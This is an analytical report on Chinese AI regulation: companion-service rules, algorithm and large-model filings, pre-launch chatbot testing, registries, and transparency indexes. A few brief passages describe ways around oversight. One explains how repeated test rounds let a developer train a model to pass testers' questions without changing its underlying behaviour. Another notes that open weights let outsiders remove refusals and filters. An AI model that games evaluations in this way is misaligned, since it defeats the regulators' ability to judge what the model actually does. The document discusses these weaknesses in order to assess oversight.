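The rules had an immediate effect. On 15 July 2026, the day they came into force, Alibaba closed the companion service in its Qianwen chatbot. Tencent had closed the one in Yuanbao two weeks earlier. ByteDance gave users of Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, three months to move their companions to its character-chat app Maoxiang. Some parents were relieved, while other people mourned characters they had talked to for years, including some that imitated dead relatives.

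Few regulators have issued a rule that changed such large products on its first day. The measures required the companies to run these services differently, but not to close them. Roeingh notes that "sustained emotional interaction" remains vague and that providers have had to decide for themselves what it covers. Companies that offered a companion feature within a general-purpose chatbot had good reason to avoid anything that might qualify. The closures may therefore show how strongly companies react to uncertainty as much as how well the rule works.

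ByteDance's choice also makes the benefit uncertain. Users could move their companions from Doubao to Maoxiang. Maoxiang's privacy policy still says that the platform "may" verify ages, and users can turn on its mode for minors just by saying they are minors. A 15-year-old who switched apps and gave a false age may be no better protected than before.

### What speed costs

The most obvious drawback of fast rule-making is vague duties. Sheehan criticized the November 2019 rules for this, and the argument over companions shows that the criticism still applies. Large companies can hire lawyers and call the regulator, but small ones have to guess what a rule requires, and they may break it or give up a lawful product.

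Procedures also pile up, because each new rule adds its own and rarely removes an old one. A start-up that wants to launch a romantic chatbot may need an algorithm filing, the large-model filing and the security assessment in the companion measures. Since March 2026 it may also need an ethics review. Latham & Watkins says the measures issued that month require an ethics committee for AI work that may pose ethical risks, and an outside expert review for certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. A companion app is almost certain to affect all three. Four reviews could catch more problems than one, but only if the reviewers look at different things or share what they find.

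Chinese courts do little to correct a badly written rule. Under Article 53 of the Administrative Litigation Law, someone who sues over an official decision can ask the court to review the lower-ranking document it was based on, but not if that document is a departmental rule. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service*, an entry in a legal database, classifies the deep synthesis rules as departmental rules. A company could therefore challenge a particular suspension or fine, but could not ask the judge to set aside the vague article behind it. The agency that wrote the article would have to clarify it.

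Regulators can also depart from the written rules. Article 25 of the recommendation rules tells officials to accept a complete filing within 30 working days. When chatbots arrived in 2023, however, regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. This turned the register into something like a licensing system before any published rule described the change. The flexibility probably helped officials respond to a new technology, but it also meant that companies could not tell from the rules what they had to do, and the public could not tell what officials were checking.

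### An AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, but no AI law

Legislation sometimes catches up with regulations that were issued first. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added Article 20, on AI. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*, translates a commentary on it by Zou Xuegeng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and "security supervision". In Zou's view, it writes into statute principles that the deep synthesis rules and generative AI measures had already established.

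The paragraph that Zou quotes places no duty on companies, defines no dangerous capability and sets no threshold at which a model needs closer examination. It is probably most useful as a legal foundation, because the CAC can now cite a parent law that mentions AI by name. If the agency wanted to require tests for cyberattack skills, for example, it could cite the phrase "risk monitoring and assessment". The agencies regulated first and the legislature endorsed their approach about four years later, which reverses the order some would expect, where a legislature sets principles and agencies then work out the details.

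A comprehensive AI law remains a promise. The official statements of 2026 show how little the wording has settled:

- In March the head of the legislature's Standing Committee promised to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026).
- In April a division chief in the legislature's own legal office signalled what MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) called a tailored approach.
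- In May the State Council included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation in its plan for the year, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports.
- In July a spokesman for the planning agency said that it would speed up the AI law, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*.
- In November another official of that agency added separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses to the promise, as Caixin reported.

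The Standing Committee ended its session three days after this last promise. Xinhua's report lists new laws on corruption, public-interest lawsuits, and Antarctica, a revised Water Law, and the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI law.

The government has not publicly ruled out such a law, and the statements since May suggest that it still intends to pass one. But Chambers describes a recent turn away from a single comprehensive statute, and Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of the law in the legislature's committee reports for 2025. Local governments are writing their own AI legislation, which the state magazine *Liaowang* presents in *AI立法地方探路* (2026) as exploratory work for national safety rules.

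There are defensible reasons to wait before passing a general AI law. A law that fixed its categories in 2023 would have missed AI companions and would have been harder to amend than a departmental rule. But some gaps are difficult to close with separate rules for each application. For instance, a rule on a type of public service will not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use, whereas a general law could if its drafters wanted it to.

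### Evidence that would show less harm

The dates in the table show how quickly the government produces rules. To show that this speed reduced harm, someone would have to measure the harm before and after a rule took effect and exclude other causes.

The companion measures offer a good opportunity to study whether rules like these work, because a baseline exists. Roeingh cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven provinces, in which over 20% showed signs of dependence on AI. Researchers could ask the same questions again in 2027. They would need to count time on every chatbot, since a fall in time on Doubao could be offset by a rise on Maoxiang. A parallel survey in a country without such rules would help to separate their effect from a decline in popularity that would have happened anyway.

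An engineering manager at one delivery platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan stated in its public filing that its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. The number of accidents per million deliveries, by month and city, would help show whether the quick rule protected riders. If accidents fell in 2022, the rule worked. If they fell only when platforms dropped their late fines in 2025 and 2026, the improvement came from the union agreements and later campaigns, and a clearer rule issued a year or two later might have protected riders sooner.

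The evidence so far is thin and not very encouraging. In 2024 Sheehan found only anecdotal reports, which described platform work as still gruelling and precarious. In August 2026 the government submitted a revised road traffic law that would ban platforms from using algorithms to force, indulge or tacitly permit traffic violations by their workers. Officials probably would not have added that clause if they thought the recommendation rules had solved the problem.

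Deepfake fraud would allow a similar test. The duty to label took effect in January 2023 and the common label format in September 2025, so monthly police figures on face-swapping and voice-cloning fraud could show whether fraud changed after either date. The police would have to count cases the same way throughout, and better detection could increase the number of recorded cases even if the rules were reducing fraud.

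Oversight of dangerous capabilities needs a different measurement, the time between a developer's first worrying test result and the day an official learns of it. Toutiao, Zao and the delivery riders were all in the news before the CAC wrote its rules, but a model that learns to find flaws in hospital software may give no public sign of it until someone uses that ability. No Chinese agency publishes figures on this delay.

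## How much regulators learn from filings and pre-launch tests

Officials can find out about a dangerous model early only if its developer has to show it to them. In China, developers do this through two procedures. Algorithm filing is mostly paperwork, completed online. Large-model filing covers public chatbots, image generators and similar services, and officials try these products before the public can use them. A company launching a new chatbot normally goes through both.

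### What goes into an algorithm filing

Under Article 24 of the recommendation rules, the operator of a public-opinion service must file within 10 working days of launch. The filing must include the operator's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a summary for the public. If the documents are complete, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to accept the filing and issue a number, which the company must display (Articles 25 and 26). Article 25 does not require officials to judge the algorithm itself, so an official who thinks it is harmful must act under another article if the documents are complete.

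Articles 27 and 28 of the recommendation algorithm rules require a company to carry out a security assessment, and let the authorities carry out their own and set a deadline for fixing any problems. Article 20 of the deep synthesis rules, in the AGORA text, requires an assessment whenever a provider launches a new product, use or function that could influence public opinion.

Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules extends the filing duty to technical supporters, so a company that is both a service provider and a technical supporter may file the same model twice. Baidu filed its Ernie model once for its own app and website and once for the version it sells to businesses, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise. In June 2023, five months after the rules took effect, the Global Times reported that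 officials had asked companies that still had not filed to do so as soon as possible.

The articles do not specify how much detail officials want, but the registry's user manual, which Sheehan and Du examined in 2022, shows some of what companies must submit. In one screenshot, the company must name every dataset it used to train the model, whether open-source or its own, and give the source of each. It must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric data, such as faces or voices, or other personal information. On another page, the company uploads its self-assessment as a PDF. The manual also mentions sections called "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but does not show them.

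Pi and colleagues report that companies must also name the person responsible for the algorithm and provide proof of employment. Companies also describe each way users reach the algorithm, the number of monthly users and any protections for minors. An official who hears of a problem therefore knows which product to examine and whom to contact.

The CAC provides separate self-assessment templates for seven types of algorithm. All seven cover measures against risk and the protection of users' rights, and the other subjects depend on the type:

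| Type of algorithm | Other subjects in the self-assessment |
|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation, search, ranking | Control of content, variety of content |
| Content filtering | Control of content |
| Dispatching and decision-making | Evaluation of decisions, model security |
| Generative AI offered to the public | Control of content, model security, data security |
| Generative AI supplied to other companies | Model security, data security |

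These differences make sense, because a delivery platform has to evaluate its dispatch decisions, while a video app has to explain how it keeps its feed varied. But the company is assessing itself, and an official can't tell from the report whether the feed is actually varied. If a company obtained its filing number with false information, the authorities must cancel the filing and, in grave cases, impose a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (Article 33). They would first have to discover that the information was false, which they can rarely do from the form alone.

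### The stricter procedure for chatbots

In April 2023 the CAC proposed that companies submit a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The proposal is in Article 6 of AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Article 17 of the final version, in the AGORA text, still requires a security assessment but no longer says when it has to take place. It also requires providers to file under the recommendation rules, which allow 10 working days from launch. On paper, a company could launch a chatbot and file the following week, but in practice it needs approval first.

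Bit Wise pieced this practice together from official documents, Chinese legal commentary and interviews between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. In the summer of 2023, officials first used an existing 2018 procedure for assessing new technologies, which also involved the police. After the final measures appeared, a separate procedure run by the CAC alone replaced it. Lawyers call the new procedure large-model filing, though regulators do not use that name. One lawyer said that the practice started first and that formal law-making may follow later.

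| | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Public-opinion services and technical supporters | Companies that offer the public a generative model they have built or adapted |
| Deadline | 10 working days after launch | Before launch, in practice |
| Where | Online | Online and in person with the local CAC office |
| What officials do | Check that the papers are complete | Read the documents, test the product and ask for changes |
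| Time for review | Up to 30 working days | Usually two to five months |
| Written basis | The recommendation rules and the CAC's manual | No explicit basis for the work done in person |

The figure of two to five months comes from *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025. The last row comes from Pi and colleagues, who wrote more than a year after Bit Wise's interviews, when formal law-making had apparently still not caught up.

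### A homework chatbot goes through both

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai's Xuhui district takes a freely available Chinese model and trains it further to help teenagers with their homework. The chatbot is ready on 1 March.

The start-up begins with the algorithm filing. It lists its datasets, which are textbooks, exam papers, and questions and answers from an online forum. Because pupils can speak to the chatbot, the company declares that it takes voice input. It fills in the template for public generative AI services and names its chief engineer as the person responsible. In early April it receives a filing number, which would complete the process for a company with a recommendation algorithm.

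The Shanghai office of the CAC then asks the start-up for a large-model filing. (Bit Wise heard conflicting accounts of whether the CAC always makes the first move or companies can apply on their own initiative.) The start-up hands in five documents:

- a longer report on its own security assessment
- its agreement with users
- the rules it gives to the people who annotate its training data
- a list of keywords that the chatbot must block
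- the questions it used to test the chatbot

It also creates accounts for the testers to use the chatbot. The testers may be officials, but some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had given this work to outside agencies, which they did not name.

In the first round, a tester asks about a political event, and the chatbot repeats a forbidden account that it learned from the forum. The start-up removes the forum data, writes a few hundred approved answers and trains the chatbot on them. In June the chatbot handles the same question correctly, but it gives the forbidden account again when a tester asks for a school essay on the event. The start-up retrains it again. In mid-August the testers are satisfied and the CAC adds the chatbot to its list, a little over four months after the start-up submitted its documents.

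The start-up could have saved time by connecting its app to an approved model without changing the model. The local CAC office would then only have registered the app, which Qian estimates takes two to three months. The start-up could also have avoided most of the process by selling to schools' head offices or launching abroad first. Bit Wise expects some companies to choose one of these routes, though industry insiders say officials sometimes ask for large-model filings for business products too. Chinese regulators see less of a company that launches abroad first, at least for a while.

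### Registration or licence

Bit Wise points out that two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy described this system in nearly opposite terms in early 2024. Angela Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and needed no licence before launching. Sheehan thought that by withholding acceptance, regulators were in practice running something closer to a licensing regime. If Sheehan is right, regulators decide which chatbots can be released to the public rather than just keeping a list of them.

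The written law supports Zhang's view. Nothing in Article 17 of the generative AI measures makes a filing a permit. Article 23 mentions administrative permits separately and requires them only where another law or regulation does.

For public chatbots, however, the evidence about practice favours Sheehan. The lawyers interviewed in 2024 described test accounts and repeated retraining, which would be unnecessary if the office only accepted forms. This evidence has limits. Bit Wise does not give the number of lawyers, their accounts sometimes conflicted, and lawyers who are paid to guide clients through the procedure have some reason to stress its difficulty. Sheehan also commented on a draft of the article. But Pi and colleagues, who worked from official documents and registry data, also describe large-model filing as a substantive review with several rounds of testing. MERICS's *Artificial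 Intelligence*, a timeline by a German research institute on China, calls the 2022 filing portal the "genesis of a licensing system".

Zhang's lawyers may well have been right about their own clients. Algorithm filing on its own is largely a formality, and local registration of apps that use an approved model appears to be one too. Far more companies go through these two processes than must submit a model for testing, so most of ten randomly chosen Chinese AI companies might well say they had not needed a licence.

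A de facto licence has drawbacks for companies. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because if it does not pass, it adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time. They would presumably never receive a formal refusal, and without one it is hard to see what they could challenge in court.

The informality is an advantage for safety because officials worried about a model's hacking capabilities could hold it back immediately, without waiting for a new rule. But outsiders cannot find out whether officials have ever done so.

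### What testers see from a test account

Regulators can try a model before the public does, which is the strongest evidence that they learn something. They also see documents from many companies, which no single company can do. An official who has handled 200 applications has seen the training data lists and annotator rules for each, and might notice what the next company has left out.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has also kept adapting the system. Pi and colleagues report that regulators built the 2025 labelling requirements into the existing filing procedures. The CAC's latest notice on approved services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), separately counts three that run on phones and one that offers human-like interaction. The rules on human-like services were then only a few months old. This supports Sheehan's argument that officials can easily add new questions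 to an existing system, though it is harder to establish whether they understand the answers.

Officials see much less of the model itself. Sheehan and Du concluded in 2022 that filing did not appear to give the government access to an algorithm's code. Bit Wise's account of large-model filing mentions documents and test accounts, but not code or weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Article 19 of the generative AI measures requires companies to give inspectors the technical support and data they need. That requirement is probably broad enough to cover the weights, but there is no public evidence that inspectors ask for them.

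Even a skilled tester can learn only so much from a test account. The tester of the homework chatbot could read its answers to the questions he thought of, but he could not tell whether retraining had removed what it learned from the forum or had only taught it to avoid one phrasing. The school essay later showed that it had only learned to avoid the phrasing. If a keyword filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, the tester also can't see how the model would have answered. With the weights, he could run the model without the filter and see what it would do if someone got around it.

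Repeated rounds of testing have a similar weakness. Each time a model fails, the company learns something about what the testers ask, and the easiest way to pass is to train on similar questions. A good tester would keep changing the questions and hold some back. The CAC has not published whether its testers do this or what they test, although everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that control of content would come first.

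### More than three approvals a working day

The officials who first discussed filings with companies reportedly understood little, but the CAC has since had several years to hire and train people. By mid-2024 the difficulty was the number of applications. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering sorting models by risk and requiring the full procedure only for the riskier ones. The agency had already relaxed its security assessments for data exports that spring, partly because it could not keep up with those either. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process" for large models and reduce companies' costs.

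The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had approved 190 models by August 2024. By the end of 2025 the total was 748 services, 446 of which the CAC had added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC reported a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026. These are large-model filings. The algorithm registry, which began earlier and also covers recommendation and other algorithms, had 5,822 entries by November 2025, according to Pi and colleagues.

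Approvals also sped up during 2026. The CAC approved 48 services in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October, or more than three per working day.

Some of this growth probably comes from better applications. Companies have had a national standard to work from since 2025, and their lawyers have had more practice. The CAC may also have found more testers. But officials who are short of time could produce the same totals by asking fewer questions about each model. To rule this out, an outsider would need to know how many people test the models and how many hours they spend on each one. Pi and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that it was still uncertain whether the authorities could fully verify what companies submit.

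Local offices have taken over part of the work. By the end of October 2026 they had registered 955 apps and functions that use an approved model directly, 224 of them in the previous two months. This resembles the sorting that the lawyer described in 2024, but here the sorting depends on whether officials have already approved the model, not on what the app does with it. An app that lets an approved model send emails and move money would presumably still qualify for the lighter procedure, although it could do more damage than a chatbot that can only reply to users.

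The market is also much bigger than the list. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026 and 10,740 companies working on large models, AI agents, robots and related products. Many of these companies offer nothing to the public, so regulators who rely on filings know little about what those companies have built.

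The CAC publishes a list of the models it approves but not of those it holds back. According to Bit Wise, the Chinese technology site 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, about 45% of which had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public. Without the number of applications, people outside the government can't calculate how often testers send a model back, and they also don't know the reasons.

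Officials know about the failures and can learn from them. Because the failures are not made public, however, other developers cannot learn what went wrong, and the case for the system's usefulness depends on the lawyers' accounts. Even a few anonymous examples of problems that testers found before a launch would be better evidence than 1,245 approvals.

### New versions that nobody files

The homework start-up gets its approval in August. In November, the developer of the free model behind the start-up's product releases a new version that is much better at mathematics and programming, and the start-up wants to use it.

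Article 24 of the recommendation rules seems to require a new entry for most new versions of a model. A company must report any change in its filed information within 10 working days. That information includes the model's training data and design, and a new version usually changes at least one of them. But companies seldom refile. Qian found that entries cover families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single "DeepSeek" entry. The deep synthesis filings were meant to track updates, but only a few developers refiled, in 2022 and 2023.

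DeepSeek's first algorithm filing appeared in June 2024, according to Pi and colleagues, seven months before the company released R1, the model that made it famous. Officials who read the filing knew that DeepSeek existed and roughly what kind of service it offered, but they could not have learned from it what R1 would be able to do.

The latest official figures show that the CAC recorded a change to just one approved service in September and October 2026, although Chinese developers must have updated many of the 1,245 services in those two months. The one change may have been Apple's. On 9 November a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported that Apple Intelligence had completed a filing for use on tablets and laptops. If so, the recorded change concerned the devices a model runs on.

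Officials may hear about new versions in other ways. Bit Wise describes continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch, much like its contact with social media platforms. An official could learn of an update over the phone, and a good official might ask for a new test account. But that depends on the official and the company, and it leaves no record for a successor.

This gap matters more for dangerous capabilities than for censorship. When the start-up changes models, its keyword list still works, and it has a strong reason to check for forbidden answers again because it remains responsible for them. It has no similar reason to check whether the new version has become good at finding flaws in software, and such abilities tend to change between versions. The assessment of new functions under the deep synthesis rules may not help, because a more capable model behind the same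 chat window is arguably not a new function.

The CAC has already written a better rule for AI companions, which requires providers to repeat their security assessment after major technical changes. Extending this requirement to all public chatbots would close much of the gap in the written rules. It would also give testers much more work, which may be one reason the CAC has not done it.

### Rewards for filing

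Other cities besides Shenzhen also pay companies to file. Xuhui, where the homework start-up is based, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, according to Qian. Dozens of cities in China's five leading AI provinces offer one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each filing. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is a low threshold because leading models train on trillions.

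Cities also compete on the number of registered models. The Beijing Municipal Government announced in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the capital had over 200 registered large models, 30% of the national total.

The subsidies probably lead some companies to file that would otherwise have delayed or avoided it, so regulators learn of models they might have missed. For a small company, 5 million yuan may cover all the legal and retraining costs. But the subsidies also make the number of filings less meaningful. Qian suspects that some entries come from companies that chose their location for the subsidies, and warns against treating the totals as a measure of innovation.

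The rewards may affect testing too. Applications go through provincial offices of the CAC, in places whose governments want to report high numbers, so testers there might feel some pressure to pass models more readily. How much this matters depends on who does the testing. Bit Wise cites conflicting accounts, some saying that provincial offices test models themselves and others that they only forward the documents to Beijing. If the central CAC makes the real decision, pressure from local governments can do little more than increase the number of applications it receives. Even then, testing a chatbot built mainly to collect a reward takes time that testers could have used for a more capable model.

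## What the public and outside researchers learn

The CAC published the first 30 entries of its algorithm registry in August 2022. Sheehan and Du read the entries and found almost no meaningful detail, although *Fortune* announced "closely-guarded details" in the headline of McGregor's *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (2022). Most entries were one page long, with six short answers under headings like "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism".

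### The formula for Weibo's hot search list

According to Weibo's entry for its hot search list, for example, the algorithm adds a topic's "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity" and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this.

Suppose the three kinds of popularity in Weibo's formula add up to 1,000 for a flood and 900 for an actor's divorce (these figures are invented). If the coefficient is 1 for the flood and 1.5 for the divorce, the divorce scores 1,350 and should rank higher. If the flood tops the list anyway, a reader cannot tell why from the formula, because Weibo might count searches over an hour or a day and could set the coefficient in many ways.

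The formula also has no term for decisions by Weibo's staff, although Article 11 of the recommendation rules requires platforms to provide for manual intervention. It has no term either for the extra weight that, according to Weibo's chief executive in 2025, the platform gives to tagged posts from media outlets. The formula therefore doesn't explain how official stories reach the top of the list.

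Companies tell the state much more that the public does not see, including the names and sources of their training datasets and how they assess their own security.

### What thousands of thin entries add up to

A long list of such entries is more useful than any one of them. Pi and colleagues compared China's registry with Britain's register of government algorithms, using official documents, submission templates and the published entries. They examined each register's aims, legal basis, scope, required information and methods of publication, but did not assess how well it works.

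The CAC releases approved entries in batches, as Word files, and offers no way to search or filter them. Anyone who wants to know how many algorithms Tencent has registered must download and combine all the files. By November 2025 the files contained 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations.

About 76% of these organisations had registered a single algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19, but the top five together had less than 2% of all entries. Generative AI made up about 87% of entries and almost all the growth since mid-2023. Pi and colleagues conclude that a register can show the structure of an industry even when it reveals little about any one system.

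The number of entries is a poor measure of a company's importance. DeepSeek had two entries, while Xiaobing, a chatbot company that grew out of Microsoft's research lab in Asia, had 14.

Britain's register is much smaller, with about 80 records by 2025, but each record is more detailed. People can search by organisation, function or region, and sign up for email alerts. One record describes a tool that two English police forces planned to use to predict domestic abuse. It lists the tool's data sources and 46 risk factors, so a criminologist could dispute the choice of factors, which isn't possible with Weibo's coefficient.

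The same record also shows how entries can stay incomplete and out of date when nobody enforces a register. The police published the record in 2022 and promised an impact assessment before they used the tool. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or noted that the tool was on hold, which Pi and colleagues had to learn from another source.

Qian combined more than 6,000 records of generative AI models and algorithms from the Chinese files and found that private companies had filed most of the models in every period since 2023. She was testing the popular view that the Chinese state directs a national race to build the most capable AI. State-owned companies were the most active part of the government, but they filed few models. China Mobile had three, China Telecom five and the IT group Inspur seven. State hospitals and banks mostly registered assistants that answer patients' or customers'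 questions.

Five provincial-level regions (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) accounted for more than 80% of the models that companies developed or put into use. Qian's records also show how the industry reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. Registrations of apps that use existing models rose about three months later, and filings of new models rose after about six months. These delays roughly match the time officials take to review each type.

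These findings apply to the number of filings, not the amount of AI. A bank's customer service assistant counts as much as a model that competes with the world's best. Many cities in the leading regions pay companies to file, so the 80% partly reflects subsidies. The filings also leave out internal company systems, overseas products and military research, and rarely record new versions of a model.

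Still, the data is good enough to correct a crude picture of Chinese AI policy, and Qian made her datasets public so that others could improve on them. The data does not show which of the models in those 6,000 records could write malware.

### Platforms explain their own algorithms

Since 2025 the largest platforms have published longer explanations of their algorithms, following promises made during the CAC's campaign on algorithms. In January 2025, Douyin promised ten transparency measures and a "safety and trust center", according to Global Times' *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency* (2025). Its rival Kuaishou said it would explain its algorithm in accessible terms, Sixth Tone reported.

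Douyin's website opened in March 2025, as TechNode reported in *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues*. According to Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*, the site explains that the app predicts what people will like from signals such as likes, follows, shares and viewing time. The site also answers common suspicions, such as that the app listens to users' conversations.

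The company later added an animated demonstration, which the state-run news site Huanqiu described in some detail. Visitors follow a video through the main steps of recommendation:

1. A "two-tower" model picks out videos that might suit the user from the more than 100 million that people post each day.
2. An "interest clock" adjusts the selection to the time of day.
3. A "Wide & Deep" model gives each remaining video a score and ranks them.
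4. Random changes add some variety, and visitors can move a slider to see how the list changes.

In the first step, a two-tower model turns the user into one list of numbers and each video into another, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. With just one number for cooking and one for football, a keen cook might be (0.9, 0.2). A cooking video at (1, 0) scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.9, and a football video at (0, 1) scores 0.2, so the cooking video is more likely to pass to the next step. Real models use far more numbers, and most of them have no simple meaning.

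This is a much better explanation than Weibo's formula because it gives the steps and what each one does. But the techniques are standard. Google researchers published Wide & Deep in 2016, so an engineer could have guessed a good part of this too. Visitors also see the algorithm work on imaginary users, so they can't check whether the real one treats a political video the same way as a cooking video.

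Douyin's website had more than 2 million visits in its first year, and the company held over 30 meetings about its algorithm with journalists and academics. In April 2026 ByteDance also published its own report on the algorithm's "social value" as a supplement to its annual social responsibility report, according to Huanqiu's *字节跳动发布2025企业社会责任报告,首次附刊《抖音算法社会价值报告》* (2026).

Other platforms had less choice about publishing. The Beijing regulator's August 2025 order covered Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and DiDi in its first batch. MLex reports that the regulator put their explanations in one section of its WeChat account, which at least makes them easy to compare.

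The best-known independent grading of such policies came too early to cover these explanations. Ranking Digital Rights (2025), an initiative that scores technology companies on users' rights, considered only policies in force on 1 August 2024. It gave Microsoft the highest score, 50%, and Alibaba and Baidu 33% each, according to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*. ByteDance scored 43%, but Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025) lists TikTok as the only ByteDance service in the ranking, so the score does not cover Douyin.

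Grading the text of an explanation would not establish whether it is true. To check that, researchers could open a few hundred accounts, use half to watch cooking videos to the end and half to skip them, and record what the app recommends next. They could repeat the test with likes, follows and shares, one signal at a time. In China each account would need a phone number registered to a real person, so the study would probably need the platform's consent or many volunteers.

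### Chinese developers on two indexes

Two indexes compare what AI developers disclose about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, the model itself and its use after release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. The institute campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, but a panel of seven outside experts gave the grades.

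| Company | Transparency index, out of 100 | Safety index, out of 4.3 | Safety index grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 (D-) | D |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 (F) | D- |
| Z.ai | Not included | 0.88 (D-) | D |
| xAI (US) | 14 | 0.65 (F) | D |
| Highest scorer | 95 (IBM) | 2.66 (C+, Anthropic) | B+ (Anthropic) |

The Chinese companies score badly on both indexes, but so do some Western ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average transparency score of about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, partly because the indicators were stricter. The image generator Midjourney tied with xAI for last place, at 14. On the safety index, the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

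American companies scored higher on average than other companies on the transparency index. The gap came from disclosure about what happens after a model is released, such as how people use it, what effects it has and how the company can be held to account. Chinese providers have to report some of this to the authorities, such as monthly user numbers, but they don't have to tell researchers.

The safety index found that none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All three got an F for risk assessment, and none published its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves. Most Western companies in the index didn't publish theirs either. Alibaba earned some credit for being more open than other Chinese developers about its models'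 tendency to misbehave.

Both indexes depend heavily on what companies make public or choose to share. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports for the transparency index, while Stanford's team compiled those for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic. People inside a company know better where to find relevant documents, so this may have lowered Alibaba's and DeepSeek's scores by a few points. Z.ai answered the safety index's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

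The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely doesn't publish them. This matters more for China than elsewhere, because Chinese developers give officials documents that no grader sees. An F for risk assessment means the panel found almost nothing to assess, so DeepSeek may still have tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

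### What open weights reveal

The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have released models with open weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Several of their American competitors keep their model weights secret. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls such Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition.

A researcher in Toronto who has a model's weights can run it without its provider's keyword filter, train away its refusals and measure how well it finds flaws in software. She can repeat the test on every new version the company releases. In some ways she can examine the model more closely than a tester in Shanghai who has only a test account, and she can publish what she finds.

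Technical papers add information that the weights do not contain. Alibaba's report on its Qwen 3 models gives the amount of training text as 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, as Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes it. The largest open model in that family uses 22 billion parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two figures by six to estimate the computation needed for training:

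6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

An outsider can therefore calculate that Alibaba trained Qwen 3 with about half of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Public registry entries don't contain enough information for this calculation. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on the transparency index for basic information about their models, so outsiders have less of this information about those models than about Qwen 3.

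The same Alibaba report scored zero for explaining how the company acquired its data. It mentions books, coding and synthetic text, but a reader can't tell which websites Alibaba copied or whether it had permission. Across the transparency index, the five companies with open weights scored better as a group than the eight without, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek and eight other companies disclosed nothing about their energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

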